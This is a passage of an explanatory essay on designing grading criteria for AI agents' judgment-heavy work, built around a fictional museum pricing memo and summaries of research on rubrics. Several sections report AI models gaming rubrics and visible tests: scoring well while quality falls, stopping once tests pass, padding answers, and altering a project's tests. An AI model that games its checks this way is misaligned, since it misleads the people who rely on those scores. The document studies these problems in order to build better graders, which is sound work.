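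That comparison uses the rubric to measure the rubric's own effect, but two others don't. For *ProactBench* (2026), eight people compared ordinary answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro with answers it wrote when shown the rubric, and they preferred the latter in about 80% of 144 comparisons. When the ordinary answer had already passed, they still preferred the one written with the rubric 70% of the time. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) had a model revise poor documents for three rounds and scored the results on a separate reference rubric. Revisions guided by a rubric improved more on average than unguided ones, so at least some of the benefit carried over to criteria the model hadn't been given. However, the starting documents were deliberately bad, which left plenty of room for improvement.

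Showing agents the tests can also give them details that a fair request would have included. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents a series of requests on the same software and, in some runs, let them see the tests for earlier requests. Scores rose by 4–5 percentage points in those runs. The visible tests showed agents when they had broken something that used to work, and revealed names and conventions that later tests relied on. OpenAI's reviewers found tests that failed good work because it lacked such a name, so the gain from revealing these details comes partly from filling gaps in the request.

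An agent can meet every criterion on a visible list and still miss a requirement the list omits. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that a check that ends the work acts as a reward, because the agent can stop once any program passes, and far more programs can pass a set of tests than can satisfy the whole specification. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed hidden ones, depending on the method and the benchmark. In one set of 55 cases, every first draft passed the visible tests, so the agent revised nothing, and allowing more rounds of revision would not have helped. Five of those drafts failed the hidden tests.

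Most designers therefore show some checks and hide others. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, lets agents use one set of checks freely on most tasks and scores them on a stricter hidden set. Its designers considered hiding all the checks but thought the instructions might then have to be unreasonably detailed. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) hides 30–60% of its tests. Many of the hidden tests are variations on the visible ones, such as the same request in different words or an order exactly at the refund limit.

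When a withheld check finds a fault, the agent has to be told about the fault to fix it, so the check is no longer hidden. For this reason, when the method in *TDAD* is used in production, a hidden test that fails becomes a visible one. The director would likewise reveal a secret criterion by explaining why a memo failed it. The director could instead disclose every standard and withhold only how it will be checked. The agent would then know that each number needs a source, but not which three numbers a trustee will trace. This method would still miss faults in the numbers the trustee doesn't trace.

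### Better graders and better criteria

A stronger grader is the simplest remedy. With one in the Scale AI study, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science, according to one of the judges. It couldn't fill the gaps in the rubrics. It also costs more, which matters to a company grading millions of training answers but very little to a museum grading one memo.

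More absence-based criteria would address the proposed cause, but they are harder to check and can penalize thorough work. GPT-5.4, for example, deducted more points from the excellent legal work than from the intermediate work. A criterion such as "contains no false claims" also helps little if the grader doesn't know which claims are false. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tested rubrics that tie each criterion to specific evidence, using 750 factual reports and a copy of each with three to five facts changed. Rubrics written from the question alone failed to rank the true report above the false one in 13.2% of pairs, compared with 6.1% for the rubrics tied to evidence. Someone has to gather that evidence first, which for a small museum could be much of the work of writing the memo.

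Fan and Yoon built both ideas into the reward. Their grader scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it. Only the lowest of the three scores counts. The total can't exceed a score for how well the answer's claims are supported overall. The capped total is then multiplied by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of the scores for relevance, coherence and concision. An answer that scores 0.9 on the criteria, 0.6 for overall support and 0.5 for Q gets 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

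Models trained this way answered 6 to 20 percentage points more questions correctly on a medical test than models trained with an ordinary rubric grader. The gain was about 3 points on a harder set of HealthBench questions. The method also paired each question with an altered version, added a reading test and revised the rubrics during training, so the results don't show how much the penalties for padding and unsupported claims contributed. The method needs several times as many judgments for each answer.

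### Leaving criteria out at random

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compare exploiting a rubric to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of one fixed set of examples. A standard way to reduce overfitting is to keep changing what the model can rely on. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, applied this to rubrics by removing a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three. They scored all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

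With all the criteria in use, an 8-billion-parameter model's science score from a strong independent judge peaked at 67.5% and then fell 21.5 points by step 600. When the researchers dropped half the criteria, the score fell 16.4 points. Dropping them improved the average score over the last 200 steps by 7 points in science and 2 in medicine. For the smallest model, dropping half the criteria made no difference in medicine.

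Dropout therefore slows the decline without stopping it. With dropout, the late average in science was 57.4%, still 10 points below the peak that the model had reached without it, so stopping the training at that peak would have worked better. A strong judge can identify the peak, at about 20 times the price of the judge used for training. Scale AI's researchers also found a cheaper signal, based on the model's own probabilities, that peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did in each of their main runs.

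Random removal works less well when several criteria reward the same thing. If a rubric contains three versions of "well organised" and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them as a block, which improved the results further. The method takes very little extra computation because it adds no calls to the grader. It is of little use to someone who wants a single memo, but a company that keeps revising an agent's standing instructions against the same rubric could try something similar.

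### Attacking the list before the work starts

A delegator can more easily borrow the method in *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which repairs rubrics before any training. One AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another agent then rewrites the rubric. The new version is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other criteria are intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

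In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, and the repaired rubric also checks the location.

On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The best competing method reached 74.0%, and rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question reached 70.1%. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The repair method needs several calls to AI models per rubric in every round. An attack can reveal only the faults that the attacker thinks of.

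The researchers also tested parts of the method separately. Looking for weaknesses without writing out a bad answer gave 71.7%, and writing answers without trying to exploit the rubric gave 72.8%, both well short of the full method. Trail of Bits asked its agent to list the shortcuts a model could take, but these figures suggest that the agent should also produce the bad work itself. The museum's director could ask an agent for the worst memo that meets all four points, then use its faults to decide what to tighten.

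### Reading the whole thing at the end

Scale AI's judges noticed the decline in quality when they weren't following the rubrics, which is a reason to end with an overall judgment. But that judgment works better as an addition to the list than as a replacement for it, because people judging without a list can miss critical requirements. *BankerToolBench* (2026) had investment bankers choose between pairs of AI-made deliverables without a checklist. When the researchers later asked about particular requirements, many bankers admitted that they had missed critical ones, such as whether the key values in a spreadsheet came from formulas or were typed in. A trustee who reads the museum's memo in one sitting could just as easily miss an invented figure.

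It also works better with something to compare. The director could keep the agent's first draft, cut both drafts to the same length, and ask a trustee who hasn't seen the scores which is better. If the trustee prefers the first draft, the later rounds probably did more to meet the criteria than to improve the memo, as seems to have happened with some of the websites Anthropic's engineer commissioned. This takes the trustee perhaps fifteen minutes. It can also leave the director in an awkward position, because a memo may meet all four criteria and still strike the trustee as poor for a reason nobody wrote down.

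## Can criteria be changed after the work has been seen?

If a trustee finds a fault in the museum's memo that no criterion covers, the director can add a criterion. The addition may repair a poor list, or it may be how a director who dislikes the memo's recommendation finds grounds to reject it. An outsider can't easily tell which has happened, because in both cases someone read the work and then changed the standard. People need criteria to judge results but often discover those criteria only while judging, so forbidding all changes doesn't solve the problem.

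### The study that named criteria drift

The term "criteria drift" comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024). The paper presents EvalGen, a tool for people who run a prompt so many times that they can't read every answer. EvalGen suggests yes-or-no criteria, and the user marks some answers good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen then picks the automatic check that agrees best with those marks. Each check is either a short program or a prompt to another model.

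Nine practitioners who use language models in their companies' products tried the tool for about an hour each. The task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Seven started with a list of criteria and two graded some answers first, but even grading first didn't produce final criteria. People kept refining their criteria as they graded more.

The criteria drifted in two ways. Some people added a criterion when they saw a kind of bad answer they hadn't foreseen. Others kept a criterion but reinterpreted it. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they failed any answer that included even one entity that wasn't, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they decided it was enough for most to be proper nouns. One of the two also admitted to marking answers bad only to stay consistent with earlier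 marks.

A reinterpretation is harder to detect than an addition, because the wording of the list may not change. In this example, it also moved the standard towards what the model was already producing. Perhaps "all" had been stricter than the participants needed, or perhaps they relaxed the standard after seeing a lot of mediocre answers. The study didn't measure whether the later criteria were better, so it can't show which explanation is right.

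Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before people have judged some outputs. That is a strong claim to base on nine practitioners, nearly all of whom worked on one task. They doubted that another hour or two of grading would have settled the criteria, because the criteria depended on the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare the practitioners to teachers, who often update a marking guide as common errors turn up and then regrade the earlier papers.

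### Do criteria settle?

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, suggests that a list of criteria can settle fairly quickly. The researchers first watched 12 people with experience of AI graders refine a model's scores by chatting with it. The participants discovered their criteria bit by bit, and one wondered, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

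The researchers then built Attune, a tool that derives criteria from the work itself. It has a model compare about a quarter of all possible pairs of items and merges the reasons for each preference into a list of criteria. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation used it to score items such as patient records, leases or student essays. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted between one and three. An emergency surgeon, for example, added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. After this early check, the experts rarely went back to the list.

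Most of their remaining changes were to how the criteria combined into a score. The surgeon wanted altered consciousness to count for more in an alcohol overdose than in an injury, and a teaching assistant wanted to add and subtract points. The museum's trustees might similarly agree within minutes that income and local access both matter, then revise the balance between them for weeks.

The experts may have settled on their criteria early because Attune had already drawn its list from the items they were about to score. The study therefore doesn't show that people can write a stable list before any work exists. It also lasted only one session and had no comparison group. A list that nobody changes may still be incomplete. Some participants added a criterion, saw that no item met it and felt reassured that Attune's list was exhaustive, although this showed only that the criterion they added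 was absent from the data.

### Learning or reacting

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) separated the two stages more cleanly. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services, and also tested five AI models. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests, such as advice for someone with Crohn's disease, after reading only the request. They then read three AI answers to each request and could revise or add criteria.

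Some of the added criteria seem to reflect what the dietitians learned from reading the answers. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an answer recommended them, and might never have thought to do so otherwise. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand before they had read any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 each afterward.

Other additions mostly described the answers being reviewed. After reading an answer that opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should give this verdict right away. Experts who had begun with clinical or teaching standards started asking for bullet points and an encouraging tone after seeing answers that had them. The AI models did this most. One added a criterion rewarding an explanation of the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out.

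Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask how much of the drift is genuine and how much is overfitting to the outputs at hand. Their design can't answer this, because they didn't test whether either set of criteria led to better judgments, and no group reconsidered its criteria without seeing any outputs. Some of the additions might have come from another 15 minutes of thought.

They advise having experts write criteria before seeing any output, so that the list reflects professional standards, and bringing the experts back later to look for errors and omissions. They haven't tried this procedure.

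### Comparing several attempts

A delegator who reads only one draft can easily mistake its quirks for requirements, while comparing several drafts shows how they differ. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper from October, presents a method for repairing rubrics based on such comparisons. Its invented example is a request to add a Total column to the Q3 sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. The table shows how three attempts do on the three criteria of a reasonable rubric for this task.

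| Criterion | Live formulas | Pasted numbers | Live formulas, but a restyled header on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a Total column | Met | Met | Met |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | Met | Met | Met |
| No other sheet is modified | Met | Met | Depends on the grader |

The workbook with pasted numbers scores the same as the one with formulas, although its totals will be wrong as soon as somebody corrects a monthly figure. The requester would surely care about that, but might not think of it until they saw the two versions side by side.

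Hasanbeig and colleagues define four defects by what happens when a grader applies the rubric to a set of attempts:

- A rubric is incomplete if attempts differ in a way that matters and no criterion covers the difference, as with the formulas and the pasted numbers.
- A criterion is unfair if attempts that do what the request intended still fail it. The benchmark in their experiment had this fault. One task asked for typed-in values to become formulas where appropriate, and the benchmark's checker counted it as an error when a model replaced a typed 0.053 with a link to a cell containing 0.053.
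- A criterion is non-discriminating if every attempt gets the same verdict. This is only a warning sign, because all the attempts may have met a requirement that the delegator still needs.
- A criterion is uncheckable if the grader can't base a verdict on the available evidence. "No other sheet is modified" comes close, since it doesn't settle whether restyling counts as modifying.

AI agents make the attempts, grade them, look for these defects and rewrite the rubric. The method is then meant to regrade the same attempts, so that any change in the scores comes from the rubric, and to freeze the version of the rubric it accepts.

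The researchers tested the rubrics on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each done by GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5. They called a workbook wrong if it matched the benchmark's reference solution in fewer than 80% of the cells that mattered. An AI grader using RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong workbooks and failed none of the workbooks that the benchmark accepted. When the grader used rubrics that a model had written from the request and the original workbook, it passed 42.6% of the wrong workbooks and failed 2.6% of the accepted ones.

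This gap is weak evidence about the effect of comparing attempts, because RubricCraft had a more carefully designed prompt for writing rubrics and access to the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook. The rubrics behind the 29.5% also drew on attempts by only one model. When the researchers graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks three times, the repaired rubrics passed 32.1% of the wrong ones and the unrepaired first drafts passed 32.7%, so the repairs made almost no difference. Most of the advantage must have come from the prompt and the reference solution, and someone who delegates a judgment-heavy task has no reference solution.

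A second version, which repaired the rubrics using attempts from all three models, tests the idea better. It changed 29 rubrics, 20 of them on tasks where the single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these 20 changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference solution was wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so disagreement between the models and the reference was often a useful signal.

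But one of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Overall, the rubrics from this version accepted 40.6% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong workbooks, more than the first drafts did. Part of the increase is real damage, and part comes from overruling faulty references, an improvement that the measure counts as an error. The researchers also tested these rubrics on the same workbooks they had used for the repairs, so nobody knows how well the changes work on other workbooks.

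Any method that learns from differences between drafts will miss a mistake they all share. If one draft of the museum's memo proposes free entry for local residents and two don't, the director will probably ask whether the list of criteria should mention who pays. But if the building's donors made free entry a condition of the gift and all three drafts overlook it, comparing them won't lead the director to add a criterion about it.

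### Rubrics that change during training

Developers who train models against rubrics have reason to keep revising them, because the model finds new ways to score well during training. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with a list of human-written criteria for each question. At every training step, another model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. Any useful difference that the list doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. For example, one question asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and its rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility gets the same full marks as one that explains why the test works. Comparing the two can lead to new criteria that reward the explanation and discourage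 the irrelevant fact.

On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the model trained this way won 55.0% of the time, compared with 46.4% for a model trained on the human-written criteria alone. After the benchmark's correction for answer length, the win rates were 30.4% and 28.0%, so much of the gain came from longer answers.

In another test, more relevant to overfitting, they scored both models on new questions using only human-written criteria that stayed fixed throughout. The model trained with changing rubrics scored 63.2 on general questions and 41.5 on expert ones, compared with 61.0 and 39.2 for the other model. The added criteria weren't part of this test, so the model had learned something from them that was useful beyond the answers they were drawn from. Training with criteria that a model drew from single answers gave nearly the same scores, 62.9 and 40.9.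 Looking at some answers may therefore matter more than looking at them in pairs.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *DR Tulu* to train a model that writes research reports. Some of the criteria they added penalize gaming, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. Without the added criteria, the model's average score across three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued.

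They drop any added criterion on which all the answers score the same, since it gives the model nothing to learn from. A delegator shouldn't copy this, because it would delete the museum's ban on invented figures as soon as every draft obeyed it. Shao and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by keeping their starting criteria throughout, as Rezaei and colleagues do. Both systems mostly add to the rubric, and the model's work can't loosen the original standard from "all" to "most".

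### Rubrics that never change

*DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, keeps its criteria fixed while testing agents on 200 tasks taken from real sessions on a commercial platform. An AI model drafts each rubric before the researchers evaluate any agent's work, and people check that it is clear, covers the task and can be assessed. The researchers then apply the same version to all 20 combinations of agent and model, so that the criteria can't adapt to one agent's output.

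Freezing also preserves any faults that the reviewers missed. If the judge can't assess a criterion from the work, the work scores zero on it, so an uncheckable criterion could lower every agent's score. Niu and colleagues didn't compare frozen rubrics with revised ones, so their results don't show which gives more accurate scores.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to because they use rubrics for different purposes. In training, the rubric is a teaching tool, and researchers can measure its effect with a separate, fixed test. In a benchmark, the rubric determines the final result, and changing it partway through would make the agents' scores impossible to compare. A delegator who is trying out an agent can revise the criteria freely, as in training. Once the delegator has to accept or reject the finished work, it is better to keep the criteria fixed, as in a benchmark.

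### Rules for an honest revision

A delegator could therefore draft criteria, revise them after seeing short trial attempts, and freeze them before the real attempt. The museum's director might write the four points unaided, keep a copy, ask two or three different models for half-page outlines, revise the list, and only then commission the memo. Szymanski and colleagues advise writing criteria first, and there is some support for looking at trials too. In Shankar and colleagues' study, the two people who graded before choosing criteria found it very useful, and one of the others thought the tool should make everybody look at 20 examples first. The three-model repairs in *RubricCraft* suggest that varied attempts reveal gaps that a single attempt does not. But nobody has tested the whole sequence on a judgment-heavy task that ends in a real decision.

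The delegator can also test a new criterion on work that wasn't used to develop it. The training experiments are the best support for this rule, though they support it only indirectly. They show that criteria drawn from observed work can improve results on new questions, and that a separate test can detect the improvement. They don't show that one person revising one list of criteria will get the same benefit.

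A small organisation also has little unseen work to test with. Suppose the director has pairs of old memos and knows which memo in each pair the trustees preferred. A worthless criterion that always favours one memo in a pair will pick the right one half the time, so success on a single pair means little. Five successes in a row would happen by luck only about 3% of the time, but testing five pairs takes ten old memos. With two or three memos, the director can at least notice if a new criterion would fail the one the trustees liked best.

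Regrading earlier work under the new list is reasonable mainly because it holds similar work to the same standard. Standards can shift during grading, as they did for the practitioners who used EvalGen, some of whom went back to correct their marks. None of these studies tested whether regrading leads to better decisions. It does make opportunistic changes harder. If a criterion invented to reject this month's memo would also have rejected one that the trustees praised in spring, the director has to reopen the earlier decision or admit that the criterion isn't essential.

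It is also reasonable to keep dated versions and give a reason for each change. Attune saves a snapshot after every refinement so that users can see which scores have changed, but the study didn't examine whether this kept anyone honest. Undeclared changes in registered medical trials suggest that saved versions achieve little unless someone compares them. The record of changes also has to include reinterpretations to be useful. If "all figures need a source" has come to mean "all important figures need a source", the director should change the wording.

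A trustee can test the written reason by asking whether the same fault would count against a memo that recommended the opposite. "It ignores the cost of running a ticket desk" is a fault only in a memo that favours charging, whereas "it leaves out a major cost of its own proposal" could apply to either. No experiment here has tried this test, but it has the same purpose as committing to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender.

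Under these rules, the director can still reject a memo with a serious fault that the list didn't mention. If the agent would have worked differently under the new criterion, the fair course is to let it write the memo again, as with a tender whose criteria change. The trustees would then receive a memo judged against version 2 of the list, along with version 1 and the reason for the change.

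## What would criteria for one judgment-heavy task look like?

The museum director's four points leave room for both gaming and narrowing. The fuller list below, a made-up example that no museum has used, is meant to leave less room for either.

### Criteria for the museum memo

The task is still a two-page memo for the trustees on whether to charge for general entry. The director returns any memo that fails one of two gates:

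1. The memo recommends one course of action in its first paragraph. The recommendation can depend on a stated condition.
2. Every figure comes from the museum's records or from a named source that the grader can open, or carries the label "estimate" and a reason.

A memo that passes both gates gets a score out of 10 and needs at least 6. Three qualities account for 8 of the points:

| Quality | Weight | Weak (no points) | Sound (half) | Strong (full) |
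|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 3 | The recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence, or a fact in the museum's files defeats it | It follows, but the memo answers only easy objections | It follows, and the memo answers the best case for the other course |
| Income and access | 3 | The memo examines only one of them | It examines both but says little about who would stop coming | It estimates both effects and describes who would stop coming |
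| Comparisons | 2 | The memo doesn't explain its choice of places | It explains why each place is similar | It also explains how each place differs from this museum |

The memo gets one point if it makes no claim that the museum's records contradict, and one point if it has no paragraph that the trustees could skip without missing something relevant to their decision.

With the memo, the agent hands over:

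- a sheet that traces each figure to a page
- every museum it considered, with a reason for each one it left out
- the records it opened, and any it looked for and couldn't find
- the points it is least sure of.

The director leaves the rest to overall judgment. A trustee who hasn't seen the score reads the memo and says whether it is good enough to vote on and what is missing. The director can reject a memo based on that answer but must write down why. The trustees decide how much income would justify losing some local visitors, because a grader shouldn't settle that for them. *Define good before judgment-heavy work* also recommends naming in advance the judgments a person still has to make.

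The first gate allows conditional answers because an agent may have good reason to write "charge, but only if the council agrees". Aich and colleagues consider a rubric faulty if it penalizes reasonable caveats that the request didn't forbid.

### Two drafts and a ten-point checklist

Suppose the director had instead written a checklist of ten topics, most of them from AIM's guide to museum pricing, and two agents had each sent in a draft.

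| Topic | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Ticket income | Yes | Yes |
| Donations | Yes | Yes |
| Local people who would stop coming | Yes | Yes |
| Prices at similar places | Yes | Yes |
| Cost of a ticket desk | Yes | Yes |
| Shop and café spending | Yes | No |
| Discounts and free tickets | Yes | No |
| How to explain the change to visitors | Yes | No |
| Timetable | No | No |

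Draft A recommends charging adults £6.75, the median price in AIM's survey for museums with up to 20,000 visits a year. This museum has 18,000. In its forecast, half of those visits would continue and bring in £4 each on average, since children and some others would pay less or nothing. That makes £36,000. After £12,000 for a ticket desk and £4,000 in lost donations, the museum would be £20,000 better off.

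Draft B recommends keeping entry free. Its agent opened the agreement for the museum's largest grant, worth £60,000 a year, and found a clause that requires free general entry. Draft A doesn't mention the clause. If the museum charged and lost the grant, it would be £40,000 worse off.

The grant is fictional, but the British government attaches a similar condition to some tax refunds. Under the *VAT Refund Scheme for museums and galleries (VAT Notice 998)*, eligible museums, both local and national, can reclaim tax that they couldn't otherwise recover. In return, they must open to the public for free at least 30 hours a week.

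Draft A scores 90% on the checklist and Draft B scores 60%, so the director would send the trustees the wrong memo. All ten points are presence-based, as was most of the weight in the medical rubrics. Draft B gets no credit for finding the clause, because the clause isn't one of the ten topics. Even a grader who knew about the clause would have to give Draft A 90%, since it covers nine of the topics.

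The fuller criteria do better, but only if the grader knows about the clause. Both drafts pass the two gates. A grader who doesn't know about the clause might give Draft A 7.5, with full marks for reasoning and comparisons, half marks for income and access, and no marks for padding. Draft B might get 6.5, because it doesn't explain its choice of museums, so Draft A still wins. Once the grader knows about the clause, Draft A loses all its points for reasoning and the point for not contradicting the records, and its score falls to 3.5. A grader would learn about the clause by reading Draft B first, but a service that starts a new grader for each draft, as Anthropic's does for each check, would prevent that.

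### The fact most likely to reverse the recommendation

The director could add a third gate:

3. The memo names the fact most likely to reverse its recommendation and shows how the agent checked it.

*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British Treasury's guide to appraising public spending, has a similar requirement. Government analysts must calculate switching values for the option they prefer. A switching value is how far a key variable would have to move before the option stopped being good value for money. The guide also warns that no single summary measure is enough to judge value for money.

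Draft A can meet the new gate without finding the clause. Its agent names the fall in visits as the greatest risk and works out the switching value. Charging costs £16,000 and brings in £4 a visit, so it pays as long as more than 4,000 visits continue. The agent then shows that similar museums kept a far larger share of their visitors than this requires. The calculation is correct and the risk is real, so a grader who hasn't heard of the clause would pass the memo.

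If the same sum includes the grant, charging would have to bring in more than £76,000, which takes over 19,000 visits. The museum has only 18,000, so it would lose money even if every visitor kept coming.

The gate therefore catches Draft A only if the grader knows about the clause or looks for it. Some benchmarks give their graders that knowledge. For *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks with many charts, drawings and scans, experts solved each task before agents tried it. The criteria state the expected answers, so the AI grader doesn't need the input files and never sees them. A grader set up this way couldn't find the clause if it had only the museum's memo and a list that didn't mention the grant. A director who had already found the clause could simply tell the agent about it.

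Alternatively, before reading the memo, the grader could search the museum's grant agreements, lease and deeds of gift for any condition on entry. That search would be easy to carry out and would catch this clause, but it would miss the kinds of surprise that nobody foresaw, such as a plan by the museum next door to drop its own charge. The general gate covers every kind of surprise but is hard to check, so the director could give the agent the general wording and the grader the narrow search. This suggestion is untested, and it would depend on how thoroughly the grader searched.

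Draft B also has to pass the gate. It might name the end of the grant as the fact most likely to change its advice and quote the page showing that the agreement has four years left.

### Weights, gates and all-or-nothing grading

A weighted sum lets good coverage make up for a serious error. Suppose the director adds an eleventh point to the checklist, "reports any funding condition on entry", with the same weight as the others. Draft A now scores 9 out of 11, or 82%, and Draft B scores 7 out of 11, or 64%. If the new point instead has weight w, the scores are 9/(10 + w) and (6 + w)/(10 + w). Draft B overtakes Draft A only when w is above 3, and Draft A falls below a pass mark of 60% only when w is above 5. Few people would give one point that much weight before they had seen a memo go wrong.

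Rough importance weights may help while more elaborate ones add little, which would reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) reports that weighting criteria by importance, instead of equally, improved agreement with preferences between pairs of answers by up to 5.79%. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria fixed, changed only how the scores were combined, and found no consistent gain, but even its simplest method gave each criterion an importance score from 1 to 5.

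A gate stops coverage from making up for an error, but it can also hide how good the rest of the work is. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint files, uses a softer rule because a strict one gave zero to attempts that had made real progress. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of rule for programming tasks. A change that fails a gate, for example by altering the project's own tests, scores 0. One that fails a "blocker" keeps its weighted score up to a cap, such as 0.60. Any other change gets its full weighted score. If missing a funding condition capped the score at 50%, Draft A's 90% on the checklist would become 50%. For a director who only accepts or rejects drafts, a cap below the pass mark has the same effect as a gate, but the cap is more useful to someone who wants to rank the failures.

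The strictest rule requires the work to meet every criterion. On the ten-topic checklist, both drafts would fail because neither has a timetable. The rule makes more sense with a short list of essentials, as in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026). Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law have an average of four criteria each and at most ten, all of them essential to the task. The best agent tested met all the criteria in 24.0% of its attempts, though it met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

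Some of these tasks ask for a single number, such as a company's price-to-earnings ratio, and have only one criterion. That can be enough, because an agent is unlikely to reach the right number without doing the earlier steps properly. But an agent could answer the museum's question correctly by tossing a coin, so the director also has to check how it reached its answer.

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to everyday errands, where it works less well. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant for four friends using 180 files of emails, receipts, vouchers and saved web pages. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed solely because they didn't name all the required sources, and they got the same grade as a recommendation for a restaurant that was closed that night. It was fair to require sources,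 since the user had asked for the files behind the decision, but the agents couldn't see that the pass condition required five particular records.

Without the benchmark's source criteria, GPT-6 Luna's pass rate rises from 18.8% to 31.9% and GPT-6 Astra's from 62.5% to 70.5%. In a benchmark, an agent fails the whole task if a source is missing. The museum director can return the memo and have the source a few minutes later, so rejecting a memo for a missing source does much less harm there.

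All-or-nothing grading also magnifies the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that the work meets, and its mistakes are independent. Perfect work then passes a list of 4 criteria 89% of the time, a list of 9 about 76% of the time, and a list of 71 about 12% of the time. Singh and colleagues, whose tasks average 71 criteria, instead score the weighted share of criteria that the work meets. Graders do make this mistake in practice. When people rechecked a sample of the ShellBench grader's verdicts, they upheld 186 of 198 passes but only 64 of 80 fails.

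*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts criteria by importance before combining them. The benchmark uses 322 real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. Experienced freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or a pitfall. A job counts as complete only if the work meets every critical and important criterion. The benchmark also reports the simple share of criteria met, which gives optional criteria as much weight as critical ones.

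Having to label each of the ten topics as critical or optional might have helped the museum's director notice that a memo could cover all of them and still give ruinous advice. Labels can also mislead. ShellBench labels criteria as concerning either correctness or safety, and the safety criterion that agents failed most often in its public tasks requires a plan for collecting a child from school. An answer that doesn't mention the child fails, so the criterion partly tests completeness. The director's criterion "breaches no funding condition" has the opposite problem. A memo that recommended free entry without anyone having read the grant agreement would meet it by luck.

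Like Tencent, Yi and colleagues told their writers to favour objective criteria, and they wanted clients to be able to check each one in a minute or two. To follow this guidance, the director would have to drop the score for quality of reasoning, and probably the third gate, because searching a cabinet of agreements takes more than two minutes. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that their quick checks miss some of what makes real clients accept work, such as taste and polish.

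### When a long list isn't worth writing

In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, which included gathering the files, solving the task and writing the criteria. That much work makes sense for a benchmark that will test many models, but for one two-page memo it could easily take longer than writing the memo.

Yi and colleagues' formula for deciding when human help is worth its cost also applies to criteria. If a list costs c to write and raises the chance of acceptable work from p to q, it is worth writing when acceptable work is worth more than c/(q − p). Suppose the list takes an hour of the director's time, at £30, and raises the chance from 60% to 80%. It is then worth writing if an acceptable memo is worth more than £150. A memo for a decision about £60,000 a year is easily worth that much. A caption for a social media post isn't, and the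 director can spot a bad one at a glance and ask for another, so even a short list would waste time. AIM advises museums to review their pricing every year, so the same list could serve for several memos, which would lower its cost per memo.

Exploratory work is also a poor fit for fixed criteria. If the director only wants to know how other small museums raise money, a list of required topics would limit the search to ideas the director already has. For such work, *Define good before judgment-heavy work* suggests asking for a bounded answer with evidence, open questions and a recommended next step.

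Asking for two drafts and comparing them is sometimes quicker, as it was for the lawyers in the legal experiment. A director who read both museum drafts would see that only one mentions the clause, and could check the grant agreement. This would take a few minutes and require no list, but it would work only because one of the agents had found the clause.
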